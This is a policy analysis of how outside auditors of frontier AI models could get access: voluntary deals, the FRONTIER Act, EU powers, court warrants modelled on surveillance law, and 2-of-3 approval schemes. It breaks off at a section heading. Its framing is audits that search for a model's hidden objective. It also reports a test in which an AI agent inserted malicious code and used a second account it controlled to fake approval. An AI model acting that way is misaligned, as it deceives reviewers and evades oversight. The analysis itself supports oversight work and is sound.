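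Voluntary access may still reveal information that a regulator would struggle to get. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A company may be more willing to show an early checkpoint to testers who can't fine it. The institutes can also start testing before release without first settling whether the law covers a model still in development. However, a company has the least reason to grant voluntary access when it has something to hide.

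Political pressure can make it hard for a company to refuse a voluntary request for access. A June 2026 White House executive order provides for the US government to preview some models before any other trusted partner. The preview is nominally voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers. RUSI points out that a company the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk, as happened to Anthropic, has little leverage to refuse. Such a company might prefer a law that limits what the government can ask for.

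### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the US Congress on July 23, 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an under secretary would license "independent verification organizations". Each very large developer would have to hire one to assess whether its safety framework and precautions keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.

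PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says the assessments would take place at least every six months and developers would have to give timely access to unredacted materials. This would be a large change from the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI chose the datasets. But "materials" suggests documents more than a running model. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would want the law to name activations and checkpoints, because a company could hand over every document in full and still offer only a chat interface to the model.

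Few companies would face this duty. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* puts the threshold at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Large developers below it would need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The newsletter, which raises concerns about burdens on new companies, warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could delay the whole industry. It credits the bill's sponsors with anticipating this, since the Government Accountability Office would report annually on the assessors' capacity and independence.

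The government would license auditors and the law would require the developer to give them access, but the developer would apparently choose its auditor from the licensed organisations, which leaves room to pick a lenient one. The government's main remedy would be to revoke licences. Fathom (2026), which developed this model of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer would go further and require review by the government itself.

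OpenAI has backed the bill to require outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's support makes the bill more likely to pass, and is also a reason to check how much the bill would require beyond what the company already offers its evaluators.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that the wider package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to start again. Democrats will control the new House, and Keith expects Frank Pallone to chair the main committee responsible for the bill (*Energy and Commerce Committee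 Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026).

California, New York and Illinois already have frontier safety laws (Illinois's is SB 315). Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal bill would "federalize" all three. Auditors would then depend on the federal act for their access rights, and could lose any right that Congress left out.

### What a public approver adds

A public authority can act on behalf of people who would suffer from a flaw but have no contract with the developer. In the earlier example with two possible harms of $10 million each, the developer would refuse any request with more than about a 17% chance of a leak, because others would bear most of the harm from a missed flaw. An authority that counted both harms in full would use the right cut-off, 50%.

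A government body has no product to sell, so an embarrassing finding about a model doesn't reduce its income. It can ask every developer the same questions on the same terms. The public could then compare companies, which is difficult when each one negotiates a different scope with a different evaluator.

But an authority can have a bias of its own, because it doesn't own the secrets it puts at risk. Suppose it counts the full $10 million of harm from a missed flaw but only $2 million of the harm from a leak, since the developer would bear the rest. Its cut-off rises to 10 / (10 + 2), or about 83%, so it would approve a request with a 70% chance of a leak. Requiring the authority to compensate the developer for leaks would correct this. Officials might also reject too many requests, because a leak from a request they approved could end their careers, while a flaw nobody looked for probably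 wouldn't.

### Expertise, spies and politics

Developers know their systems far better than any regulator does, and the best evaluators can earn more outside government. The EU has responded by bringing in outside experts. Its scientific panel includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Experts can tell the Commission which checkpoint to ask for, but it would still depend on the developer's staff to learn which records exist inside the company.

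An agency with access to several companies' models would be a more valuable target for spies than any single evaluator, especially if it kept copies. The EU rules don't require it to keep copies, since evaluators can work on the developer's infrastructure. The Commission could adopt a policy of leaving weights there unless the developer's systems were themselves under suspicion. Spies could still steal evaluators' reports and passwords, and those would be easier to exploit if the developer had switched off its logs.

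On June 12, 2026, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic cut off every customer because it couldn't easily separate foreign nationals from other users. RUSI sees the order as a sign that governments are turning access to AI into a national security matter, where fewer people make the decisions and the public can't examine them. The order restricted access rather than compelling it, but a government could misuse either power for political ends, to favour a friendly company or punish a critical one.

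RUSI contrasts this with the AI Office, whose powers and grounds for using them are public. A developer that receives an access order from the Commission can at least check it against the law and contest it in court. However, "systemic risk" is a broad ground, and an authority could apply it more readily to foreign companies than to local ones. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Fear of American retaliation might also stop the Commission from ordering an evaluation it should order, and nobody outside the Commission would see that decision.

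Under the AI Act, the Commission decides whether an evaluation is necessary, orders the access, chooses the experts, judges the results and imposes any fine. Officials who ordered access to a model may be reluctant to report that they found nothing. The developer's right to a hearing and review by the Court of Justice limit this risk, but mostly after the evaluators have had access. The Digital Services Act handles this better because the researchers who do the work don't approve the access request, and they have to publish their results. The Commission could get some of the same benefit by letting its experts publish their findings, with trade secrets removed.

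### Accountability, speed and misuse under public approval

A public approver is more accountable than a developer when it orders access. The Commission has to give reasons, and a court can examine them. These safeguards don't apply when the Commission decides not to evaluate a model. Article 40 is better in this respect because it lets researchers file an application that the regulator has to decide by a deadline. An AI regulator could accept applications from qualified auditors in the same way and publish how many it refused and why.

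Speed is the weakest point so far. METR and Redwood began work at OpenAI on July 29, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The Commission received the companies' written replies almost four months after that. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission's powers began only in August and OpenAI had invited METR and Redwood in. The Commission could also move faster, since the law sets no minimum period for providing access to a model and a standing list of experts could be prepared in advance. If a developer refused access, though, the Commission might have to choose between fining it too late and blocking its model from the market.

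Preventing misuse by evaluators depends on the same controls as in any other design, and the Commission can require its experts to maintain good security. Misuse by the developer becomes harder because it no longer chooses the questions or the auditors. This design adds the risk of misuse by the authority itself. That risk is smaller where the law limits the purpose of each order and another body can check the order before access begins.

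## Approval by a judge or judge-like body

Under the AI Act, a court can review the Commission's access order only after the Commission has issued it. Judicial-style approval would require that check before anyone got access.

No judge or judge-like body approves access for audits of frontier AI models. The California laws and the FRONTIER Act cover registering or licensing auditors, and the EU gives power over access to the Commission. None lets an auditor ask a judge for access to a model. The mediator that Brundage and colleagues propose could only help the auditor and the AI company agree. Evidence on how a judge would handle such requests must therefore come from lawsuits against AI companies, and from inspections and surveillance, where judges have approved access for decades.

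### From application to appeal

The hypothetical team looking for a hidden objective would first swear that the statements in its access request are true. Knowingly lying in the request, for example about a team member's work history, could then be a crime.

The judge would test whether access is necessary, meaning that nothing less sensitive would answer the question, and proportionate, meaning that the value of the answer justifies the risk. The team's search of the post-training data would probably pass both tests. Its request for activations might fail the necessity test, given the results of AuditBench. A copy of the weights could be necessary if the team had good reason to distrust the developer's interface, but it could still be disproportionate because the developer can't retrieve a leaked copy. OpenAI already applies something like the necessity test. ITPro quotes it as giving assessors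 access "based on what each evaluation needs", but OpenAI itself decides what each evaluation needs.

An AI developer can usually attend the hearing and explain why a dataset is risky to share, because it will learn about the audit anyway when it has to create the accounts. By contrast, police who want a wiretap see the judge without telling the suspect, because a warning would defeat the purpose. If the audit team fears that the developer will delete records, the judge could order the developer to preserve them before the developer learns of the application, then hold a full hearing a few days later.

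If the application succeeds, the judge issues a limited order. When the order expires, the team reports what it opened, exported and deleted. Either side can appeal to a higher court.

### Training data in copyright suits

Authors and newspapers have sued AI companies for training models on their work without permission. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other through a process called discovery. In 2024, lawyers for Sarah Silverman and other authors agreed with OpenAI on terms for inspecting its training data. Futurism describes this as the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see the data. A federal magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

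The lawyers had to work in a secure room at OpenAI's headquarters, on a computer without internet access. They had to show identification, sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave their phones outside. They could take notes on a computer in the room but couldn't copy any training data into them. According to TechStory, OpenAI's representatives supervised the transfer of the notes to another device each evening.

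Later cases used similar terms. The table compares the terms in two documents. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) covers data that Microsoft held in the New York Times case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) contains terms that Anthropic and a group of authors proposed.

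| Term | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Data used to post-train OpenAI's models | Training data and source code |
| Notice of a visit | Five days | Five business days, after the first visit |
| Notice of each visitor's name | Five business days | Three days |
| Software | Search tools, plus others that Microsoft approves and can't unreasonably refuse | Python with four packages for analysing data and text, plus others on reasonable request |
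| Notes | No copied data, but statistics such as match scores are allowed | No copied data, and Anthropic's lawyers shouldn't read the notes |
| Supervision | From outside the room, only to prevent copying | The same |
| Deadline to answer a request for excerpts | Seven business days | Five business days |

The rule on supervision would suit an AI audit because it lets the company watch for theft without following the visitors' analysis. Microsoft must also provide a nearby room with internet access where nobody monitors them. Evaluators in OpenAI's summer pilot, by contrast, had escorts. The software would suit an audit less well, because Python's text tools can find copied articles but the team would need very different equipment to run a frontier model and read its activations.

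If the company objects to releasing an excerpt, the two sides have three business days to discuss it before the plaintiffs can go to the judge. Under Microsoft's terms, a disputed excerpt could take ten business days to reach the court.

In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results the lawyers had stored on a machine OpenAI provided for the inspections. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original folder structure and file names, so the recovered data couldn't reliably show where the newspapers' articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change the lawyers had requested and denied that any files were lost. Whoever was at fault, an access order should require a backup of the auditor's work that the developer can't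 erase.

A judge may also decide that inspection isn't enough. In the authors' case, OpenAI offered to produce only 20,000 words of the English Colang dataset and warned that handing over all of it would put it on a less secure system. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that the court ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset anyway. The judge required a new security protocol, which was filed under seal so that it couldn't help an attacker. If a judge took the same approach to model weights, the second copy would be a security concern for the developer even under a good protocol.

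Appeals have offered limited protection. In late 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. In a memorandum to the district judge, OpenAI (2025) objected to the order and said that Wang had refused to pause it during the appeal. OpenAI expected to have to make the data available within days unless the district judge stepped in. A win after that would have come too late for OpenAI and its users, who weren't parties to the case. A short automatic pause would make more sense when disclosure can't be undone.

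Lawsuits are also far too slow for an audit before a model's release. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and Wang approved the Microsoft protocol almost 15 months later. Only the parties to a lawsuit can use discovery, so an evaluator with no legal claim against the developer can't use it to search for a hidden objective.

California's suit against OpenAI might eventually open up safety records. The attorney general served an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued on November 16, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). His office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither report mentions an order to inspect OpenAI's models or systems, and no court had ruled on the allegations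 when they were published. The state could seek inspections during discovery, and the injunctions it requests might require outside checks if it wins. The injunctions could matter more than the penalties of $2,500 per violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 reported incidents as one violation.

### Inspecting without suspicion

An auditor often can't allege that a company did something wrong, as a plaintiff has to, because the audit is meant to find out whether it did. US courts have dealt with the same problem in safety inspections.

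In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that a San Francisco tenant had the right to refuse housing inspectors who came without a warrant, but it set a lower standard for that warrant than for a criminal search. Police normally have to show probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime. The housing inspectors only had to follow reasonable standards for inspecting an area, based on such things as the time since the last inspection or the type of building, and didn't need to know anything about the condition of the tenant's home.

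*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) extended this to workplace safety inspections. The owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business had turned away a federal inspector whose agency had selected the business for inspection. The Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant. The agency could get one by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, even if nobody had complained. It could also apply without warning the owner.

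An AI regulator could adopt a plan to audit every developer's most capable model twice a year, with an extra audit whenever an agent escapes a test. A judge would check that the plan was reasonable and covered the developer to be audited. This would make it harder for officials to single out a company that had criticised the government.

But the judge wouldn't consider whether the particular audit was worth its risks. That may be acceptable for a walk around a workshop, where the inspector sees little that a thief could use. For access to model internals or training data, a judge should also test whether the access is necessary and proportionate. The two cases also involved government inspectors, so private auditors would need a law that let them apply for warrants or an agency willing to apply on their behalf. Courts allow some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries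 such as firearms and liquor, so Congress might be able to leave judges out if it regulated frontier AI as tightly.

### Britain's double lock

Britain requires two approvals for its most intrusive surveillance powers. A senior minister approves the warrant, and then a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve it. For police hacking, a senior officer takes the minister's place. A ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025) calls the two approvals the "double lock" and says authorities must show that any use of the powers is necessary and proportionate.

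The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions using the principles that courts apply to government decisions. This mainly means checking that the conclusions were lawful and reasonable, rather than making the decision afresh. A commissioner who refuses approval must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the head of the group, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, to decide.

For frontier AI, an agency could propose an audit and a judge could check the proposal. The agency would supply technical knowledge that the judge lacks, and the judge would have no stake in the agency's plans. Requiring a second approval might stop a bad order, but it would also add another point at which a justified audit could be refused.

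The commissioners' office, IPCO, also inspects how authorities use their warrants. A judge who saw only the applications would never learn whether people obeyed the orders. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). But even IPCO can have trouble getting evidence. In 2023, the foreign secretary refused to give the commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by a public authority, and the commissioner didn't get them until September 2024.

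### The US surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government can monitor suspected spies and terrorists, mainly inside the United States. Its 11 judges come from ordinary federal courts and take week-long turns on duty. They usually hear only from the government.

At the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the government normally has to submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court says its staff don't tell the government who the next duty judge is until the deadline for that week's drafts has passed, so that the government can't pick a sympathetic judge. A court lawyer then questions the government and writes an analysis of the draft's weaknesses. The judge can ask for more facts, hold a hearing, add conditions or signal a refusal. The government can revise the application or drop it. A judge who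 denies a final application has to give reasons.

The court also approves the rules for Section 702, a large programme that targets foreigners abroad, without ruling on each target. If the judge finds a flaw in the rules, the government must fix it within 30 days or stop the affected activity. The court says it has required substantive changes to every Section 702 application it has decided since 2015. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, reports that the court approved a new certification for counternarcotics surveillance in April 2025, after an earlier denial. A judge could approve the rules for a developer's recurring audits in the same way, which would save time on each audit but leave more decisions to whoever applied the rules.

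A company that receives an order can challenge it. Yahoo refused to comply in 2007 and lost its challenge. In 2022, a company whose name remains secret persuaded the court to modify a directive, and the appeals court upheld the change.

### What approval rates can prove

Critics have long called this court a rubber stamp. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected only 21 applications in the roughly 40 years before 2017, when it denied 26 in full and 50 in part. Some of that increase is probably due to a change in counting. The Justice Department's traditional figures cover only final applications, while the 2017 figures, from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, also include drafts that the government changed or abandoned after hearing the judge's view.

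The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) published both counts for 2025. The table shows them beside IPCO's figures for Britain in 2024. The last row covers requests for communications data, such as who called whom and when. Trained IPCO staff, not judges, decide those requests.

| Applications | Total | Approved unchanged | Changed, partly denied or returned | Refused in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
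| US electronic surveillance, final versions | 250 | 242 | 8 | 0 |
| US surveillance and searches, counted from the first draft | 257 | 157 | 97 | 3 |
| UK interception and hacking warrants | 6,095 | 6,086, including any revised first | Not given for these warrants alone | 9 |
| UK communications data decided by IPCO | 320,539 | 291,345 | 29,129 | 65 |

The US court changed or refused 39% of applications in 2025 when counted from the first draft, up from about 26% in 2024. It changed or refused 3% of final versions in 2025. British staff rejected only 65 requests for communications data but returned more than 29,000, most often because the applicant hadn't shown that the data was necessary. The court's defenders are therefore right that a low refusal rate doesn't prove that applications go unread.

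British judicial commissioners considered more than 7,000 applications of various kinds in 2024, refused 13 and asked for clarification in 93 cases. These numbers make the British warrants harder to defend, though lawyers and ministers had probably removed many weak applications before they reached a commissioner. The figures can't show how many were removed, or whether the commissioners would have refused them.

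Frequent changes also don't prove that a judge approves the right applications. The US courts count shortening an order or adding a reporting requirement as a modification, and a judge could do either while missing a false statement central to the case. The surveillance court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them. The judges had reviewed the applications without the facts that the government left out.

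A better test would be to give a random sample of applications to a second judge who doesn't know the first judge's decision. If the two often disagreed, the result would depend too much on which judge reviewed the application. Planting applications with known flaws could show how often judges miss those flaws.

Withdrawn applications would also warrant more suspicion at an approval gate for AI audits. The US government can redraft its application and resubmit it a week later, but an evaluator with two weeks before a model's release may give up. A wrongful refusal would then be recorded as a withdrawal.

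### Urgent approval with later review

Britain and the United States both let surveillance start before a judge has approved it in urgent cases. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner has to decide on an urgent warrant by the end of the third working day after the day it was issued. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. In the United States, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance but has to notify a judge at the time and file an application within seven days. If the court rejects the application, the government generally can't use the results as evidence.

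Britain regularly uses urgent approval for surveillance warrants. In 2024, it accounted for 264 of 3,058 interception warrants (9%) and 565 of 3,028 hacking warrants (19%). A growing number of communications data requests marked for urgent operational needs also put pressure on staff at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office. Some of that growth may reflect real emergencies, but applicants also have an incentive to choose the faster route.

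The same procedure could save much of the time available for a short audit. If a team had 14 days before release, a seven-day wait for a decision would use up half of them. Under urgent approval, an agency official could let the team start on Monday, and a judge would have until Thursday to confirm the access. If the judge refused or missed the deadline, the developer would close the accounts and the team would delete its working files.

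Urgent approval suits queries and searches of incident records, because closing an account early prevents most of the possible harm. It does not suit access to a copy of the weights, which someone could steal on the first day. An order to preserve evidence is the easiest to approve urgently, since the developer only has to keep what it already has.

An applicant who asks for an urgent decision should have to explain what would be lost by waiting for an ordinary one, to discourage false emergencies. An upcoming release date would be a good reason, but the case would be weaker if the auditor had known the date for a month and applied only two days before it.

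### Opposing advocates and technical advisers

One-sided hearings depend on the applicant's honesty. In July 2026, IPCO published its *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court*, about false evidence that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave in cases connected with an agent known as X. These cases weren't warrant applications, and MI5's opponent in the High Court, the BBC, had its own records of conversations with MI5 that contradicted the evidence. A judge hearing only from MI5 wouldn't have had those records.

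The US surveillance court can appoint an outside adviser, called an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), to argue points the government might leave out. It must normally do so when an application raises a new or significant legal question, and when it reviews Section 702 rules. In 2024, the courts made seven such appointments, and the surveillance court received 352 applications outside Section 702. The court says that most cases involve settled law and familiar technology, and that an amicus can cause delay.

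An adviser should be routine at first, because neither the law nor the technology would be settled for AI audits. The adviser's job would depend on who was missing from the hearing. If the judge excluded the developer because the auditor suspected deception, an adviser with security clearance could argue the developer's side. If the developer and auditor both attended, the adviser could speak for users whose conversations appear in the logs and members of the public whom a flaw might harm. The developer might raise users' privacy only when it suited the company, and an auditor eager for data might not raise it at all.

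Technical advisers would help a judge decide how much access to grant. A judge is unlikely to know how many of a model's hidden layers a lie-detection audit needs, and without an adviser might grant access to all of them or none.

IPCO has a Technology Advisory Panel of experts from universities, government and industry. It advises on new technology and on how to use surveillance powers while intruding less on privacy. Its members also join inspections at agencies such as MI5, where they can see how systems work in practice. Members of a similar panel for AI would need to disclose their ties to both the developer and the team making the request.

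### Accountability, speed and misuse before a judge

Approval by a judge offers the strongest accountability of the designs discussed so far. Both the developer and the auditor can appeal the decision, and the judge has no commercial interest in the model or enforcement campaign to justify. But this helps auditors only if the law lets them apply to the judge directly instead of waiting for an agency to act. The judge would also need to publish the reasons for each decision, with secrets removed, so that the public can check whether it was fair.

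Approval is faster when a specialised body already exists. Copyright plaintiffs had to negotiate a protocol in each lawsuit, while the surveillance court has standard procedures, security-cleared staff and a judge on duty every week. Its eleven part-time judges handled 257 surveillance and search applications in 2025. There are so few AI auditors that an AI panel would probably receive fewer requests and could be small. But its members would get less practice and might forget the technical details between cases.

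Underfunding can also slow approval. IPCO's funding for 2025/26 is £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, while demand is growing. It has warned that further cuts could mean longer waits for decisions on communications data. A developer that wanted fewer audits could lobby for cuts to the approving body's budget without contesting any orders.

A judge can prevent misuse mainly by narrowing a request and punishing anyone who breaks the order. Assigning judges secretly and having random cases reviewed a second time would make favouritism harder. But a dishonest application can fool a judge, particularly if the judge hears only from the applicant, and access granted by court order still needs the usual controls to prevent theft.

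Not every request would need a hearing. In *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the Supreme Court expected most businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant. Most developers might likewise agree to queries and requests for ordinary documents, especially if a judge could order more than they would offer. The panel could then spend its time on disputed requests and on the few assets, such as copies of the weights, that should require a judge's approval even when the developer agrees.

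## Approval by several parties together

If a copy of the weights needs a judge's approval as well as the developer's, two separate parties must approve it. Multi-party approval extends this to other groups of approvers and other k-of-n rules, in which at least k of the n parties must approve.

Nobody seems to have used a 2-of-3 vote to decide what an AI auditor may see. The case for one rests on arithmetic, simpler two-party systems for protecting AI models, and older arrangements for internet security and chemical weapons.

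### Choosing the rule

A unanimity (n-of-n) rule gives every approver a veto, as in Britain's double lock. A majority rule such as 2-of-3 allows access despite one objection. A mixed rule gives only one party a veto. For example, access might require consent from the developer and at least one of two other approvers.

Under an objection rule, access opens on a set date unless enough approvers object. If all n approvers vote, a rule that lets m objections stop a request is equivalent to k-of-n approval with k = n − m + 1. The rules differ when approvers don't answer. If two of three approvers never answer, the request is blocked under 2-of-3 approval but goes through under a rule that takes two objections to stop it.

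An objection rule, under which access goes ahead unless an approver objects, suits access that the developer can safely withdraw later, such as ordinary queries. For a copy of the weights, an approver's failure to respond shouldn't count as agreement.

### Who should vote

The obvious candidates for joint approval are the developer, a regulator and an independent security reviewer, meaning an organisation that assesses protections against theft and takes no part in the audit. The reviewer has no stake in selling the model, as the developer does, or in defending an investigation, as the regulator does.

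A majority vote can partly cancel out the biases of the developer and the regulator. In the earlier examples, the developer would refuse any request with more than about a 17% chance of a leak, and the regulator would accept up to about 83%, because each ignored most of the other's losses. A reviewer who counted both harms in full would accept up to 50%. If all three put the chance at 30%, the developer would vote no and the others yes. At 60%, only the regulator would vote yes. A 2-of-3 vote would therefore approve the first request and refuse the second, matching the reviewer's decision each time, while a unanimity rule would refuse both, as the developer would.

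This works only if the reviewer is independent. A developer that picks and pays the reviewer may in effect hold two of the three votes. Software projects face a cruder version of this problem. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a July test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The agent used a second account it controlled to make it look as if someone else had approved the change.

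The regulator, developer and reviewer should either all assess the whole request or each have a veto limited to their own subject. Otherwise, two of them could outvote the third on something they haven't examined. Suppose the regulator considers only whether the audit is useful, and the reviewer considers only whether the auditor's equipment is secure. If the reviewer finds a serious weakness in the equipment, the regulator and developer could still approve the request.

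Approvers who share an employer add less protection than the same number of independent approvers would, because they answer to the same managers and would be hurt by the same embarrassing findings. Approvers from different organisations can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same information. For example, the Carter Page surveillance applications omitted relevant facts, and three judges reading them would have lacked those facts just as one judge did.

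### How the errors combine

Let a be the chance that an approver wrongly approves a request that should fail, and r the chance that an approver wrongly refuses one that should pass. If the approvers err independently, the binomial formula gives the error rates for the whole gate. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers from n:

> Wrongful-grant rate = sum of C(n, i) × aⁱ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n
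>
> Wrongful-refusal rate = sum of C(n, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n − k + 1 to n

The sums start at different points because a bad request gets through when at least k approvers wrongly approve it, but a good request fails when at least n − k + 1 wrongly refuse it. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two mistakes are enough to cause either error. The wrongful-grant rate is 3a²(1 − a) + a³, where the first term covers the three ways exactly two approvers can be wrong and the second covers all three being wrong.

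The table is illustrative. It assumes each approver wrongly approves 5% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones. It also assumes reply times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 days, so most replies come fairly soon and a few take much longer.

| Rule | Wrongful grants | Wrongful refusals | Mean wait for enough replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 5% | 10% | 10 days |
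| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 2.8% | 8.3 days |
| One party with a veto, plus one of two others | 0.49% | 10.9% | 11.7 days |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 27.1% | 18.3 days |

The 2-of-3 rule does better than a single approver in every column. It can even be faster, because it doesn't have to wait for the slowest of the three approvers. On average, the first of three replies arrives after 3.3 days, the second after 8.3 and the third after 18.3. If the request arrived 14 days before a model's release, the chance of getting enough replies in time would be 75% with a single approver, 85% with the 2-of-3 rule and 43% if all three approvers had to reply.

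These waits are for replies, which may be refusals, so if the first two approvers disagree, the auditor has to wait for the third. The comparison also assumes that each of the three approvers is as careful as a single approver would be, which would take about three times as much staff time.

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful grants but leads to the refusal of more than a quarter of good requests. For 1,000 requests, of which 100 should be refused, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 would prevent 0.7 wrongful grants on average and cause about 219 more wrongful refusals. This would be worthwhile only if a wrongful grant did more than about 300 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. In the earlier example of a copy of the weights, it did 99 times as much harm, so a 2-of-3 vote would be better even there.

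The result depends on how many requests are bad and on whether one approver always votes the same way. If a developer votes against every request, a 2-of-3 rule requires both other approvers to vote in favor, and wrongful refusals rise from 2.8% to 19%. If an approver votes for every request, either of the others can grant access alone, and wrongful grants rise from 0.725% to 9.75%, almost twice the rate for one careful approver.

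### When approvers fail together

The assumption that errors are independent makes the wrongful-grant figures look better than they would be in practice. Suppose that for 2% of bad requests, something misleads all the approvers at once, such as a false description of how an interface protects the weights. For the other 98%, they err independently as before. The wrongful-grant rate under 2-of-3 becomes:

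> 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 = about 0.027, or 2.7%

That is nearly four times the original figure. Under 3-of-3, the rate rises from 0.0125% to about 2.01%, so most of the apparent benefit of unanimity disappears. The rate would not fall below 2% even if a hundred approvers all had to agree.

Giving one approver its own source of evidence would help more. The security reviewer could test the interface directly instead of reading the developer's description. If this halved the chance of a shared failure from 2% to 1%, the 2-of-3 rate would fall to about 1.7%. That is lower than the rate under unanimity with a 2% chance of shared failure, and it adds no wrongful refusals.

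### Splitting a key

An approval rule normally works only if the person who runs the system obeys it. For an encrypted file, cryptography can enforce the required number of approvals. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret, such as a decryption key, into n shares so that any k of them recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

The 2-of-3 version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't. Suppose the secret is 7. The person splitting it picks a random slope, here 3, and does all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11:

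> f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The developer's share is f(1) = 10. The regulator's share is 2, the remainder when f(2) = 13 is divided by 11, and the security reviewer's is 5, the remainder when f(3) = 16 is divided by 11.

If the developer and regulator combine their shares, they get a slope of 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from the developer's share gives 10 − 3 = 7. The regulator and reviewer get the same slope, 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from the regulator's share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11.

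On its own, the developer knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 10, a secret of 1 with a slope of 9, and so on for all 11 possibilities, so the share doesn't make any of them more likely. Real systems use numbers too large to guess. For a 3-of-n rule, they use a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine one.

For an audit, the developer could encrypt a copy of the weights and split the key among the three approvers. Neither the auditor nor someone who stole the file could decrypt it unless two approvers combined their shares. The developer would still have the original weights, though, and could refuse to make the copy. A dishonest approver could also prevent decryption by submitting a false share. If the regulator submitted 3 instead of 2, it and the developer would compute the wrong secret, 6, and the basic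 scheme wouldn't reveal who had cheated. Once the auditor has decrypted the file, the approvers can't use the split key to control what happens to it.

### Two-party authorisation at Anthropic

AI companies already use shared approval for their own staff. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI. Under this system, nobody would have permanent access to critical systems, and employees would have to ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason.

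By May 2025, Anthropic had automated its process for multi-party approval of access to model weights. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access must authenticate with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

Under a two-person rule, one person makes the request and only the other reviews it. The rule is most useful against an outsider who has stolen an employee's account, because the thief would also have to fool or compromise the second person. Anthropic makes a similar claim for the rule, but said in 2025 that it was still reducing exceptions to its security controls. Any exceptions to the two-person rule would weaken its protection.

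The two-party rule is weaker against employees. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its protections didn't cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That includes anyone who can apply under the two-party rule. Anthropic also removed some information about the rule from the report for public safety reasons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that two-party approval was still one of ten listed controls that summer, and that the public version redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which.

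A second employee is in a poor position to refuse a senior manager who may be able to fire them. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. An outside approver would make such protection more realistic. For a copy of the weights, a developer could keep the same software and security keys but have the independent reviewer give the second authorisation.

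### A shared approval for test code

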